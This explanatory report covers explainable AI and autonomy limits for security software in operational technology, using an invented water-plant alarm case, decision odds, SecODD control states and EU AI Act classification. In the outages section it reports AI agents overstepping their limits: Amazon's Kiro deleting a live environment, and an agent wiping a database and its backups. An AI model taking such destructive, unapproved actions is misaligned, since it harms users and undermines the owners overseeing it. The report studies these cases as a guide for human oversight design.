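# Explainable AI for high-stakes security decisions: requirements, operator trust and auditability

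## What a security system decides, and who asks for its reasons

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people who use them. In infrastructure security, those people work with software that monitors a power grid, a water plant or a factory for signs of a cyberattack. Traditionally, such software raised an alarm and staff responded. An autonomous security system can also respond to a suspected attack without waiting for a person. The operator supervises the system and can approve or override its actions. The infrastructure company runs the service and deploys the system.

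The software protects operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. In July 2026 two US federal agencies, the FBI and EPA (2026), warned that water utilities in at least seven states had reported attacks on programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run this kind of equipment. Some of the attacks had degraded water operations. The intruders changed passwords and network addresses, which locked staff out of the equipment. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* (CISA is the US cybersecurity agency) reports boil-water notices and, at some utilities, sustained manual operation.

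### From a sensor reading to an action

In this invented example, a plant filters river water, doses it with chlorine and pumps it to a town. A controller reads the chlorine concentration from an analyser and adjusts the speed of the dosing pump to keep the concentration steady. At 02:14 on a Sunday the chlorine reading drops, the dosing pump speeds up, and a maintenance laptop that normally connects on weekdays opens a session with the controller.

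The security system takes in measurements from the process (chlorine, flow, tank level, pump speed) and a copy of the network traffic, showing which machine sent which command to which controller. *Explainable hybrid intrusion detection for SCADA/ICS* (2026), a review of 40 studies on detecting attacks in industrial control systems, places the points where traffic is copied at the boundaries between zones of the plant's network. The software typically receives sensor readings only through the controllers, so an intruder who has taken over a controller may be able to falsify what it reports. According to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026), attackers in incidents related to the July attacks altered the data on operators' displays and disabled alarm and shutdown logic.

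A detector turns these inputs into a score. Signature-based detectors compare traffic with a library of known attacks. They give few false alarms but miss attacks that are not in the library. Specification-based detectors check rules that engineers have derived from the plant's design, such as requiring chlorine to rise within ten minutes of the dosing pump speeding up. These rules are easy to read but take a lot of work to maintain. Anomaly detectors learn normal behaviour from past data and raise an alarm when measurements depart from it. They can catch new kinds of attack, but they may also react to a replacement sensor or a burst water main. Hybrid designs usually combine signatures with anomaly detection.

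At 02:14 the plant's anomaly detector outputs a score of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score measures how unusual the last few minutes look, not the probability of an attack, and the two differ greatly where attacks are rare. The review gives false-positive rates of 0.8 to 2.1 per cent for hybrid detectors in controlled evaluations. For a detector that scores the plant once a minute, or 1,440 times a day, those rates would mean roughly 12 to 30 false alarms daily (fewer separate episodes if the alarms come in runs), with perhaps no real attack all year. Security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch security alerts and respond to them, have the same problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large centre where about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were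 linked to a true attack.

A policy, in this plant a short list of rules that the company's staff wrote, then turns the score into an action. Above 0.70 the software alerts the operator. Above 0.85 it blocks the suspicious connection. Above 0.90 it isolates the controller from the network, if the operator approves, and above 0.98 it requests a shutdown of the pumps that feed the town. An alert changes nothing in the plant. Isolation leaves the controller running, but neither an intruder nor the control room can reach it. Explaining why the software proposed isolation therefore means explaining both why the model gave a score of 0.94 and why the policy calls for isolation at that score. Explanation methods for machine learning mostly deal with the score, so somebody has to supply the reasons for the threshold separately.

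The software can wait for a person's approval before it acts, or it can act at once and leave the operator to reverse the action. A fast attack may not leave time to wait. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test in which the consultancy had AI models attack a laboratory copy of a factory network. In one run, the attack went from the outer perimeter to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In that time, a defender would have to notice the alarm, read it, check a pump and decide what to do. After the decision, a firewall, a network switch or the controller itself carries out the command.

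### Why stopping a plant differs from stopping a laptop

In an office, disconnecting an infected laptop or rebooting a server may disrupt someone's work for an afternoon. The US standards institute NIST says in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that rebooting is usually unacceptable in OT, where even a moment's downtime may be too much and staff often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Office security puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first, while a plant puts human safety first and protection of the process second. NIST rules out any security measure that impairs safety. OT equipment typically lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment, and some of it cannot log its own errors, which makes incidents harder to reconstruct.

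Shutting down a water plant can itself do harm. The FBI listed loss of pressure and flooding among the effects of the July attacks and warned, according to Mondaq, that low pressure could let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Shutting down the pumps that feed the town would also lower the pressure, so a false shutdown, made when no attack is happening, could expose the town to the same contamination as a successful attack.

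A safety instrumented system, which NIST describes as typical of refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants, brings a process to a safe state when a measured value crosses a limit that engineers set in advance. The reason for its action is easy to state, for example that the pressure passed the limit. An autonomous security system may call for a shutdown based on an inference about an intruder while every physical measurement still looks normal, so the operator cannot confirm the inference by looking at a gauge.

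### How much the software does alone in 2026

Most security teams now use AI, but few let it act by itself. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells such software, 14 per cent of security professionals said AI in their security operations centre can act independently, including some repairs. Another 70 per cent said it acts with human approval, and 13 per cent said it only makes recommendations. Chief information security officers were more likely to report independent action (18 per cent) than threat analysts (9 per cent), who work closer to the alerts.

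In the same survey, 89 per cent of respondents said they had good visibility into the reasoning behind AI outputs, but 74 per cent were limiting the software's autonomy until explainability improves. These figures are hard to reconcile. The second is probably more informative because it describes what teams do rather than how well informed they feel, though the survey comes from a vendor of AI security tools, which has an interest in both figures. Other surveys show similar gaps. Torq's *AI SOC Report* (2026), also from a vendor, found that 92 per cent were confident that AI could contain an attack, but 37 per cent used it for that. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) found that 79 per cent of SOCs had AI tools, but 36 per cent had built them into a defined workflow.

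All these figures cover SOCs, which may protect e-mail accounts as well as industrial equipment such as pumps. They do not show what share of control rooms let software act alone, but that share is likely to be lower. Even Darktrace concedes that autonomous response can make people apprehensive where uptime is essential.

Some products do act inside OT. SiliconANGLE's *Nozomi Networks brings automated threat prevention to OT environments with Arc update* (2025) describes three settings that customers can choose from in Nozomi Arc, which runs on the computers in a plant. Detection mode only monitors, quarantine mode blocks a malicious file and keeps it for forensic analysis, and delete mode removes it. Nozomi added these settings in October 2025. Darktrace's *Three ways AI secures operational technology* describes a product that cuts off anomalous behaviour while the device goes on working.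 The infrastructure company can set it to run fully autonomously or to wait for human confirmation, either device by device or for a whole section of the network.

Both vendors are describing their own products, and the actions they describe affect files and network behaviour. Neither describes software closing a valve, although blocking a connection can have the same effect if the valve depends on it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

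### Explanation, trust and auditability

An explanation, the operator's trust and the auditor's ability to reconstruct a decision can each be present without the others, but discussions of these systems often conflate them.

| Term | Meaning | At the water plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretable model | A model whose own decision rule a person can read and follow | "Raise an alarm if the dosing pump runs fast for ten minutes and chlorine does not rise." |
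| Post-hoc explanation | An account of a decision that a separate method produces after an opaque model has made it | A second program names the chlorine reading as the main cause of the 0.94. |
| Attribution | A post-hoc explanation that gives each input a share of the responsibility for the output | Chlorine reading 61 per cent, pump speed 22, laptop session 9, everything else 8. |
| Fidelity | How closely an explanation matches what the model computed | Low, if the model reacted mainly to the laptop and the explanation names chlorine. |
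| Trust | The operator's belief that the system will perform well | She expects the alarm to be right because the last five were. |
| Reliance | What the operator does: accept or reject the system's output | She presses "approve". |
| Calibrated reliance | Accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong | She approves isolation during real attacks and refuses it when a sensor has failed. |
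| Auditability | The property that an outsider can establish afterwards what the system decided, on what inputs, by which version and under whose authority | An inspector can tell in March who or what isolated the controller in June. |

An operator who has little trust in the system may still rely on it, approving its proposal because time is short and refusing feels riskier.

Paul, Vijayshankar and Macwan (2024) give an example of a post-hoc explanation in *Demystifying Cyberattacks*. They took data from an experiment with simulated and real solar equipment, distorted some values and blanked others, and trained a classifier to detect the changes. They then applied LIME, a method that varies the inputs of a single case, records how the model's output changes and fits a simpler model to the result. For one alarm, LIME identified the forecast power of one inverter as the strongest push towards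 "anomalous". Three other inputs pushed towards "normal", and the paper infers that the attack had not touched them. This does not follow, because LIME describes how the model responded to those values, and a model can treat a forged value as normal if it is plausible.

The classifier's near-perfect results are also weak evidence of how it would perform in a working plant, because only 84 of the 1,452 test cases were normal and the paper warns of possible overfitting or data leakage.

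Explanation methods are still uncommon in research on industrial intrusion detection. *Explainable hybrid intrusion detection for SCADA/ICS* found that only two of ten recent studies implemented one. CISA calls it an open question whether existing methods would be adequate for operational technology (OT).

### One alarm, three readers

Back at the plant, the software is prompting the operator to approve isolating the dosing controller. Nobody in the control room knows the cause. An analyser that a technician installed on Saturday has begun to read low, so the controller is adding more chlorine to make up for a shortage that does not exist. The technician has logged in from home to have a look.

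The operator has minutes to decide. If the alarm comes with no reasons, she cannot tell a false positive from a serious breach, the danger Paul and colleagues describe. The attribution in the table helps only a little. It ranks the chlorine reading first but does not show whether the water is really short of chlorine or how isolation would affect the dosing. Two plain sentences would help her more: "The chlorine reading and the pump speed do not match, so test a sample by hand. Isolation will leave the pump dosing with no way to correct it from here." A hand test would show more chlorine than the screen does, so she would know that the reading is wrong, though not yet whether a fault or an intruder caused the error. Approving isolation would do harm here, because it would cut the control room off from a controller that is overdosing the town.

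On Monday an engineer has to find the fault and stop the alarm from recurring. The attribution is useful here because it points to the analyser, and a comparison with the old instrument shows the drift. The engineer also needs the raw readings and the exact version of the detector to replay the night and check that a correction works. The two sentences given to the operator contain none of this. If the attribution has low fidelity, the engineer may spend a week on the analyser when the fault is in how the model treats night-time logins.

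Suppose the operator did approve, and nine months later an auditor has to establish who was responsible for the overdosing. The auditor will want to know which version of the detector was running, who set the isolation threshold at 0.90, what the operator's screen showed and whether she had the authority to refuse. An attribution doesn't contain those facts. Rerunning the explanation method won't help either if the company has since retrained the detector, because the result would describe a different model. The auditor needs the decision record, which contains the stored inputs, versions, scores, commands and human actions for that decision. A complete record can establish who was responsible even when nobody can explain why the model scored the night at 0.94, but it would not have helped the operator at 02:14.

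## Deciding which actions the system may take on its own

The water plant's proposed policy sets the score thresholds at 0.90 for isolation and 0.98 for a shutdown, but the detector's scores are not enough to justify either threshold. To set them, the company has to know how often an alarm is a real attack, and how the harm from a false shutdown compares with the harm from a missed attack.

### The odds behind an alarm

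In an illustrative plant, a detector scores each of the year's 525,600 one-minute windows, ten of which contain an attack. It raises an alarm in 99 per cent of the attack windows and in 0.1 per cent of the rest, a much lower false alarm rate than hybrid detectors have reached in controlled evaluations. Over the year it produces about 10 true alarms and 526 false ones, so the probability that any one alarm is real is just under 2 per cent.

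Suppose a false shutdown costs $2 million and a missed attack costs $20 million. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, shutting down has the lower expected cost when p × 20 million is greater than (1 − p) × 2 million, or when the odds that the alarm is real are better than 1 to 10. With the alarm alone, the odds are 1 to 53, so the operator's check has to raise them by a factor of about 5.3 to justify stopping the plant.

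The strength of a check is the share of real attacks it confirms divided by the share of false alarms it confirms. An operator who confirms 90 per cent of real attacks and 10 per cent of false alarms raises the odds that an attack is real ninefold, which is enough to justify a shutdown. If she confirms 30 per cent of false alarms, she raises the odds only threefold, and the company would do better never to shut down.

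| Policy | False shutdowns a year | Attacks not stopped | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never shut down | 0 | 10 | $200 million |
| Shut down on every alarm | 526 | 0.1 | $1,053 million |
| Shut down after a check that confirms 90% of attacks and 10% of false alarms | 53 | 1.1 | $127 million |
| Shut down after a check that confirms 90% of attacks and 30% of false alarms | 158 | 1.1 | $337 million |

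The costs are invented but not unrealistic. In a Palo Alto Networks survey, unplanned downtime cost infrastructure companies a mean of $288,563 an hour, according to Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026). At that rate, about seven hours of downtime would cost $2 million. In a separate Honeywell survey, covered in Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026), respondents' most significant incidents caused an average of 16.2 hours of downtime. Both companies sell security products, and an average across industries cannot replace a plant's own figures.

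Several assumptions matter more than the prices. The example assumes ten attack windows a year, which is probably far too many for one plant. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites a vendor's count of 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025. With one attack window a year, the odds fall to 1 to 531, and the check has to raise them by a factor of 53. The example also treats each minute as a separate event, but a real attack lasts many minutes and false alarms come in runs, so a company should count episodes. It assumes that a prompt shutdown stops the attack completely, and that the $20 million is what the shutdown saves after subtracting its own cost. It also expresses everything in money, which is awkward when the harm is contaminated drinking water.

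The check must also draw on evidence that the detector has not used. If the operator only rechecks the chlorine reading behind the alarm, and an intruder has falsified it, she will have no good reason to confirm or dismiss the alarm. Testing the water by hand, or calling the technician whose laptop is connected, would give her new evidence.

An explanation that lists the inputs that raised the score can direct the operator to the right check, or remind her of something the model has no record of, such as the analyser that somebody replaced on Saturday. The list does not by itself make an attack more likely, but a good explanation would improve the ratio of correct to wrong confirmations or shorten the time she needs to reach one. Sometimes she has little data to check against. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* summarises findings from the security company Dragos, which says that fewer than 10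 per cent of OT networks have network monitoring. In 30 per cent of the incidents Dragos handled in 2025, the investigation began with a hunch, and in most cases nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack.

### When the attack moves faster than the review

Suppose now that half the attacks do their damage before the operator finishes her review. A shutdown she approves then saves $10 million on average, instead of the $20 million it saves when she always finishes in time. The odds of a real attack required to justify a shutdown therefore rise to 1 to 5, and the check has to be 10.6 times as likely to confirm an attack as a false alarm. A check that is only nine times as likely to do so is no longer worthwhile, because it breaks even when about 41 per cent of attacks do their damage before she finishes.

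A fast attack justifies letting the software act without asking the operator, but only if the action costs less than shutting down the plant. The odds that an alarm is real are still 1 to 53 without the operator, and a shutdown on every alarm would still cost more than $1 billion a year. At those odds, an immediate response pays if a mistaken one costs less than one fifty-third of what a correct one saves, or about $377,000.

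Blocking the maintenance laptop might cost $50,000 in lost work when the alarm is false. Blocking it on all 526 false alarms would cost about $26 million a year, far less than the losses from the attacks it would prevent if blocking worked every time. If blocking stopped only half of the attacks, the highest acceptable cost of a false block would drop to about $188,000, still well above $50,000. The software can block the laptop first and ask the operator about the shutdown afterwards, and the block may delay the intruder while the operator tests the water.

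So the company should set the limit for each action separately. "Autonomous" as a setting for the whole product is too coarse.

### Writing the limit down

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose a way to specify limits on what software in a security operations centre may do on its own. They borrow the operational design domain from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car may drive itself, for example on motorways in dry weather. They applied SecODD on paper to two invented failures and acknowledge that they have not measured it in a working centre.

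The security version of the domain is a set of permitted combinations of asset, time window, data sensitivity and response. In the paper's example of an office network, the software may isolate a non-production computer during supervised normal operation. It needs two approvals for production accounts and may never revoke credentials across the whole organisation. Because the limit covers combinations, the company can permit a response on a machine on Tuesday and forbid it on the same machine during Saturday's maintenance. If the software has no current information about maintenance, it only proposes responses.

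That last rule would have applied at the water plant at 02:14 if someone had entered the new analyser as a change in progress. The software would then have had no authority to contain the supposed attack on its own. But the rule depends on staff keeping the entry up to date, and they may not do so during a weekend job.

Kang and colleagues also allow the set of actions the system may take on its own to expand temporarily. The system may be allowed to isolate a production machine that is normally off limits if there are strong signs of ransomware and recent proof that nobody has tampered with the system. This exception needs care because an intruder who can fake a severe alarm may be able to make the company's own software cut off a machine.

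Within these limits, the software is always in one of four control states. The last column of this table shows how each state applies to the water plant.

| Control state | What the software may do | At the water plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory | Propose an action and wait for a person to approve it | Propose isolating the dosing controller |
| Reversible automated | Act alone, if it can undo the action within a set time | Block the laptop's session |
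| High-impact automated | Act alone on critical systems, with authorisation in advance and a compulsory review afterwards | Stop the pumps that feed the town |
| Halt | Nothing beyond a minimum, because the company has suspended it | Leave the plant as it is and call staff |

Alarms, overrides and failed software updates move the system between states. Given the example's figures, the plant should not use the high-impact state for its pumps, because an alarm alone never produces odds high enough to justify a shutdown.

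SecODD then takes into account the probability that a qualified person can override the software within a set time, given the software's state and the time of day and week. The company estimates this probability from records of how fast staff acknowledged past alerts, whether the override channel was working and who was on call. If operators overrode the software in time in 28 of 40 night drills, the estimate for nights is 0.7. The estimate for a Tuesday morning might be much higher, so a policy that is safe then may not be safe on a Sunday night.

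Returning the system to the advisory state when this probability is low means that nothing is done if nobody answers its proposal, even though the move seems cautious. The probability also measures only whether a person can step in, so an operator who clears every prompt in ten seconds without reading it would score very well. Kang and colleagues require that the operator be able to understand the action as well as override it, but they offer no comparable measure of understanding.

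Their other conditions are easier to test. Staff must rehearse the reversal of every reversible action, and if the rehearsal fails or takes too long, the software loses its authority until it passes. Staff must also be able to halt it through at least two independent channels. (The framework has logging rules too, so that an investigator can check all this later.)

For a plant, the four dimensions leave out the state of the physical process. At a pumping station, this matters more than data sensitivity, which is far more important in an office. If the pumps stop when the water tower is full, the town has hours before it loses pressure, but if the tower is empty, it loses pressure almost at once. SecODD's provision for context could include this information, but the company's engineers would have to supply it.

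A written limit also offers little protection if the software can exceed it. A SANS Institute survey, reported in Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), asked about AI in industrial automation and process control, a wider field than security. Of the deployments in operation, 26 per cent could write data or commands back to control systems, and for another 26 per cent respondents did not know whether they could. Such a setup usually joins an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and none of them documents what the combination can do. Checks outside the model can enforce limits even if nobody can explain the model. The survey's author, Michael Hoffman, recommends placing checks between the AI and the controller to reject values outside the equipment's limits and cap how fast a value can change.

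### Isolation as an alternative to shutdown

Much official planning in 2026 concerns isolating operational technology from business networks and outside companies, a response more drastic than blocking one laptop but less drastic than stopping the plant. Isolation is the first goal of CI Fortify, a planning initiative for critical infrastructure that CISA launched in May. It is meant to let essential services continue instead of shutting down completely (American Hospital Association, 2026). The second goal is recovery, for which companies document their systems, back up critical files and practise replacing components or switching to manual operation.

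CISA asks companies to plan for a scenario in which they can't trust the telephone network, the internet or their suppliers, and intruders already have a foothold in the plant (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*). Cybersecurity Dive quotes CISA as saying that companies should be able to run safely in isolation "for weeks to months".

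The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners followed in July with a guide on how to isolate. Its example, a fictitious electricity transmission company, proceeds in five steps:

1. Disable access to the plant's systems for remote workers.
2. Disable remote access from inside the company's own premises.
3. Cut all connections between OT and other networks.
4. Cut lower-priority connections to other OT networks.
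5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The guide tells companies to define the trigger for each step in advance. That suits a security system well, because the trigger gives staff a readable reason for the action, however the detector works internally. A company could let software take step 1 and keep step 5 for people.

The steps also show a fault in the water plant's policy, which skips step 1 and cuts off the dosing controller immediately. Step 1 alone would have ended the technician's remote session from home and left the operator in charge of the dosing.

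Isolation also has drawbacks. According to the guide, it interrupts communication between systems and forces staff into manual procedures. Over a longer period, software goes without security updates and staff carry files in on removable media, which may be infected. Isolation also does nothing about an intruder who is already inside. When CISA launched the initiative, Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, told Infosecurity Magazine that isolation is not enough without controls inside the plant's network.

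Few companies know how long they could run without their central control software. SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode, without that software, for more than 48 hours. Only 15 per cent said yes, 34 per cent said partially and 40 per cent did not know, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026). Security chiefs in a smaller sample, asked about a full compromise of the office network, were far more confident. All of them expected the plant to keep running, 38 per cent of them indefinitely on isolated systems. The practitioners are more believable because they would have to do the work, and leaders reported that only 58 per cent of their exercises require plant managers and frontline staff to take part.

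Running a plant by hand is harder than running it in isolation with its own control software, so the 15 per cent figure does not directly measure readiness for CISA's scenario. It is still relevant because a reversible action can turn into a shutdown if the software isolates the wrong thing and staff cannot run the process by hand. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* mentions a year-long shutdown in the same survey.

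### Outages that defenders caused

Real cases of defensive measures stopping a service are easy to find, but people often wrongly cite them as evidence about autonomous AI.

The Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, stopped for six days in 2021. Company staff ordered the shutdown as a precaution after ransomware got into the company's computers. TechRepublic's *Industrial Systems Under Siege* recounts the fuel shortages and a state of emergency affecting 17 states, and uses the common shorthand that a cyberattack shut the pipeline down.

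In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that took down computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. Dark Reading's *When Cybersecurity Tools Backfire* explains that the update contained new threat signatures. No model had mistaken those computers for compromised ones. Kang and colleagues cite the outage only to show that security tools can interrupt services, and they note that it was not a containment error by an autonomous system.

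In May 2025, a control system at another security company, SentinelOne, retrieved an empty backup of a routing table and automatically removed critical network routes, according to Techzine's *SentinelOne* (2025). The action involved no judgement about an attack. Customers' computers stayed protected, but for hours their security staff could not see what was happening on them.

The largest precautionary shutdown of 2026 was also a human decision. On 21 October, governments and companies took sites offline after details leaked of two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites. Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) lists the Dutch identity service DigiD and the Paris police prefecture among those affected. Belgium's foreign ministry also disconnected its sites, although the national cybersecurity centre had recorded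 no attacks on Belgian websites.

It is hard to tell, even afterwards, whether these were false shutdowns. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports that the network company Cloudflare saw hundreds of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws within two hours of the announcement. Two days later CrowdStrike had still not observed a successful attempt, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*, but on 26 October CISA added the flaws to its list of those that attackers are exploiting. A company measuring its own false shutdown rate will have the same difficulty, because a shutdown that works removes the evidence of what would have happened without it.

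A string of outages in mid-November 2026 set off similar speculation about AI. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority were among those affected, and IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that none of them found evidence of an attack. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* attributes some of the disruption, including at banks, to hurried patches for flaws that AI had discovered. IBTimes UK attributes JPMorgan's outage to a software bug. Neither account reports that a defensive AI system disconnected anything.

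Published reports from 2025 and 2026 appear to contain no case of an AI system interrupting a service because it wrongly detected an attack. The closest case involves Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. According to Docker, a company that sells tools to software developers, Kiro was fixing a bug in December 2025 when it deleted the live environment to rebuild it, which took down a cost-reporting service in one Chinese region for 13 hours. The agent had the engineer's full permissions and was not required to get approval. Amazon then required a second person to review any AI-initiated change to live systems, according to the developer site DZone.

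The lack of a documented case of security software shutting down a plant by mistake is weak evidence that such errors are rare. Few companies let the software act on its own, and a company that had such a shutdown would have little reason to publicise it. SANS found that 72 per cent of industrial incidents led to downtime, but the reported figure does not separate downtime caused by attackers from downtime caused by defenders.

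### Human approval against speed

The case for requiring approval follows from the odds. Most alarms are false, a shutdown is expensive, and the operator can find out things the detector has no access to. Hoffman recommends that a person sign off on safety-related changes. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, reach a similar position from standards, law and research on crises, without experiments of their own. They distinguish four arrangements:

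- The system acts with no person involved, as when it balances loads on a power grid within milliseconds.
- It acts under supervision, and a person can interrupt it.
- It must wait for approval, which they recommend where a mistake could do major harm.
- People set the goals and limits in advance and handle the crises that no model has anticipated.

The important distinction is whether a person supervises the system's actions or must approve them first. If a supervisor is slow to respond, the system's action stays in effect, but if the system has to wait for approval, a delay lets the attack continue.

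Opponents say that approval comes too late. In *Containing AI agents of chaos*, Vallas describes an AI agent that wiped a company's customer database and its backups in nine seconds. He argues that by the time staff have reviewed and escalated an alert, the damage may be done. Vallas works for Goldilock Secure and argues for physical disconnection on demand, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but other evidence supports his point about speed. In the Booz Allen test, an attack crossed a factory network in 16 minutes. Experts cited in the Hindustan Times article *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline* say that attackers can now find and exploit weaknesses in hours, where it used to take weeks or months. For much the same reason, the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, asks the US government in its November 2026 report *The Missing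 Pillar of AI Security* to help bring AI-enabled defences into industrial plants.

In most incidents, however, detection takes much longer than the operator's review. SANS found that companies detected only 41 per cent of their industrial incidents within 24 hours. When an intruder has been inside for days, spending five minutes on a phone call and a water test makes little difference. Speed is a strong reason to let software block a connection at once, but a much weaker reason to let it stop the pumps.

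The worry that approval becomes a formality is harder to answer. The example's detector sends its operator about three alarms every two days, and 98 per cent of them are false. If she learns to approve every shutdown, the plant still pays the billion-dollar cost of shutting down on every alarm, and if she learns to refuse them all, the company has paid for a detector that stops no attacks. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a continuous stream of alerts can overload operators, causing them to respond late or misread what they see.

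A company can measure whether this has happened by mixing simulated attacks and known false alarms into ordinary shifts and counting how many of each the operator approves. If the ratio falls below 5.3, her approval no longer justifies a shutdown, however carefully the company has documented it. Sending her fewer requests should help, which is another reason to let the software make low-impact, reversible blocks without asking. Experiments with operators are needed to find out whether better explanations raise the ratio.

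The policy must also specify what happens when no one responds to a request. With the example's figures, a shutdown request should lapse, because the odds that an unchecked alarm is a real attack are only 1 to 53, but the block on the suspicious connection should stay until someone has reviewed it. If a missed attack cost more than about $106 million and a false shutdown still cost $2 million, the alarm alone would justify a shutdown, and the software should stop the plant without waiting for a response.

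## Finding out what European law requires

SecODD's limits are voluntary, but a water company in the European Union has to comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. Most of the Act's duties concern systems classed as high-risk. The provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, must meet some of these duties, and the deployer, which uses the system, must meet the rest. The infrastructure company is normally a deployer.

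*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July. It postponed the high-risk duties but, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, left the core requirements unchanged. For most infrastructure, the duties now start on 2 December 2027. Plant equipment stays in use so long that a compliance officer reviewing a purchase today should assume the duties will matter during the equipment's lifetime.

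### Is the system high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in the running of water, gas, heating and electricity supplies, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. The Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. Recital 55, part of the explanatory preamble, describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property. It adds that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify.

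The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply these words to examples. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* web page, which repeats the examples, still calls the guidelines a draft.

Under the draft, the system must be a safety component and serve one of the sectors in point 2. The company using it must also be a critical entity, meaning that a member state has designated it under a separate directive on resilience. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, points out that the same system falls outside the high-risk class if a company without that designation uses it. The provider may not know which of its customers have been designated, and the European Commission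 does not expect customers to disclose this. A designated company can instead write the high-risk requirements into its purchasing contract. Point 2 doesn't cover factories or oil pipelines, and the draft also leaves out safety components used in nuclear energy production.

According to the draft, software that waits for an operator's approval can be just as high-risk as software that acts alone, because human involvement does not change the system's intended purpose. Article 6(3) exempts systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, but under the draft, scoring data is unlikely to count as narrow procedural work, and recommending an action in a specific case is not preparatory. A detector that outputs a score of 0.94 and proposes isolating a controller would therefore not qualify on either ground. McCann FitzGerald also expects the exemption to be of little use for infrastructure.

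Software that only reads network traffic and raises alerts is the easiest case. One of the draft's examples of a system that is not high-risk is a monitor that looks for suspicious traffic on a power grid's communication networks and alerts security staff. In this example, the monitor operates independently of the systems that control the grid.

The water plant's detector also reads chlorine, flow and tank level, and the draft is inconsistent about systems that monitor such operating data. Its high-risk examples include an AI pressure sensor in a water network, and a system that detects anomalies in a grid's operating data to support decisions about stability or shutdown. But it exempts a system that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, and another that warns the control centre of coming outages. An alarm that helps an operator decide whether to shut down a plant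 fits both groups. Whether such an alarm is high-risk probably depends on what else protects the plant, since under the draft, assessors should consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm. A plant with a conventional safety instrumented system would then have a better case for exemption than one that relies on the detector.

A system's intended purpose also includes the uses the provider describes in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If the provider advertises an anomaly detector as giving early warning of dosing faults as well as attacks, its purpose is no longer solely cybersecurity. A line in the terms of service that rules out high-risk uses will not keep the system out of the high-risk category if the rest of the material promotes those uses.

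A tool that isolates network segments is harder to classify. Its purpose is to stop intruders, and the draft's exempt examples include an AI honeypot, a decoy that attracts attackers and neutralises threats in real time, so acting on an attack does not by itself make a tool high-risk. But on the Sunday night at the water plant, isolating the dosing controller would have left the pump overdosing the town's water. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system can qualify as a safety component because of the consequences of a malfunction, even if its purpose has nothing to do with safety. The draft's infrastructure chapter makes little use of this criterion. Its test is whether the system has a direct protective role, and the isolation tool is exempt under that test.

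A court might disagree, because the exclusion appears only in a recital. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. The company could argue that recital 55 only clarifies what "safety component" means for infrastructure. The Commission's draft supports that argument, but a company whose tool can cut off a controller should not treat the question as settled.

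In a designated company, a system that both protects the process physically and responds to attacks is high-risk. An example is a system that stops the dosing pump when chlorine reaches a dangerous level and also disconnects intruders. Its purpose is not solely cybersecurity, and the draft lists triggering a safe stop among the functions of a safety component. The provider can't avoid this classification by splitting the product into modules, because the draft treats modules, including AI agents that work together, as one system if their joint output influences a decision. The provider can keep a part out of scope only if it is genuinely separable. A conventional interlock that stops the pump at a fixed limit is not normally an AI system, so the company could leave physical protection to the interlock and use AI only against intruders.

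The water plant's policy of requesting a shutdown of the town's pumps at a score of 0.98 probably belongs with this last case, since the shutdown is meant to keep unsafe water away from people. If the vendor sold the detector only for alerts and the company connected its score to the pumps, the company may have changed the system's intended purpose. Under Article 25, it would then take on the provider's duties as well as its own.

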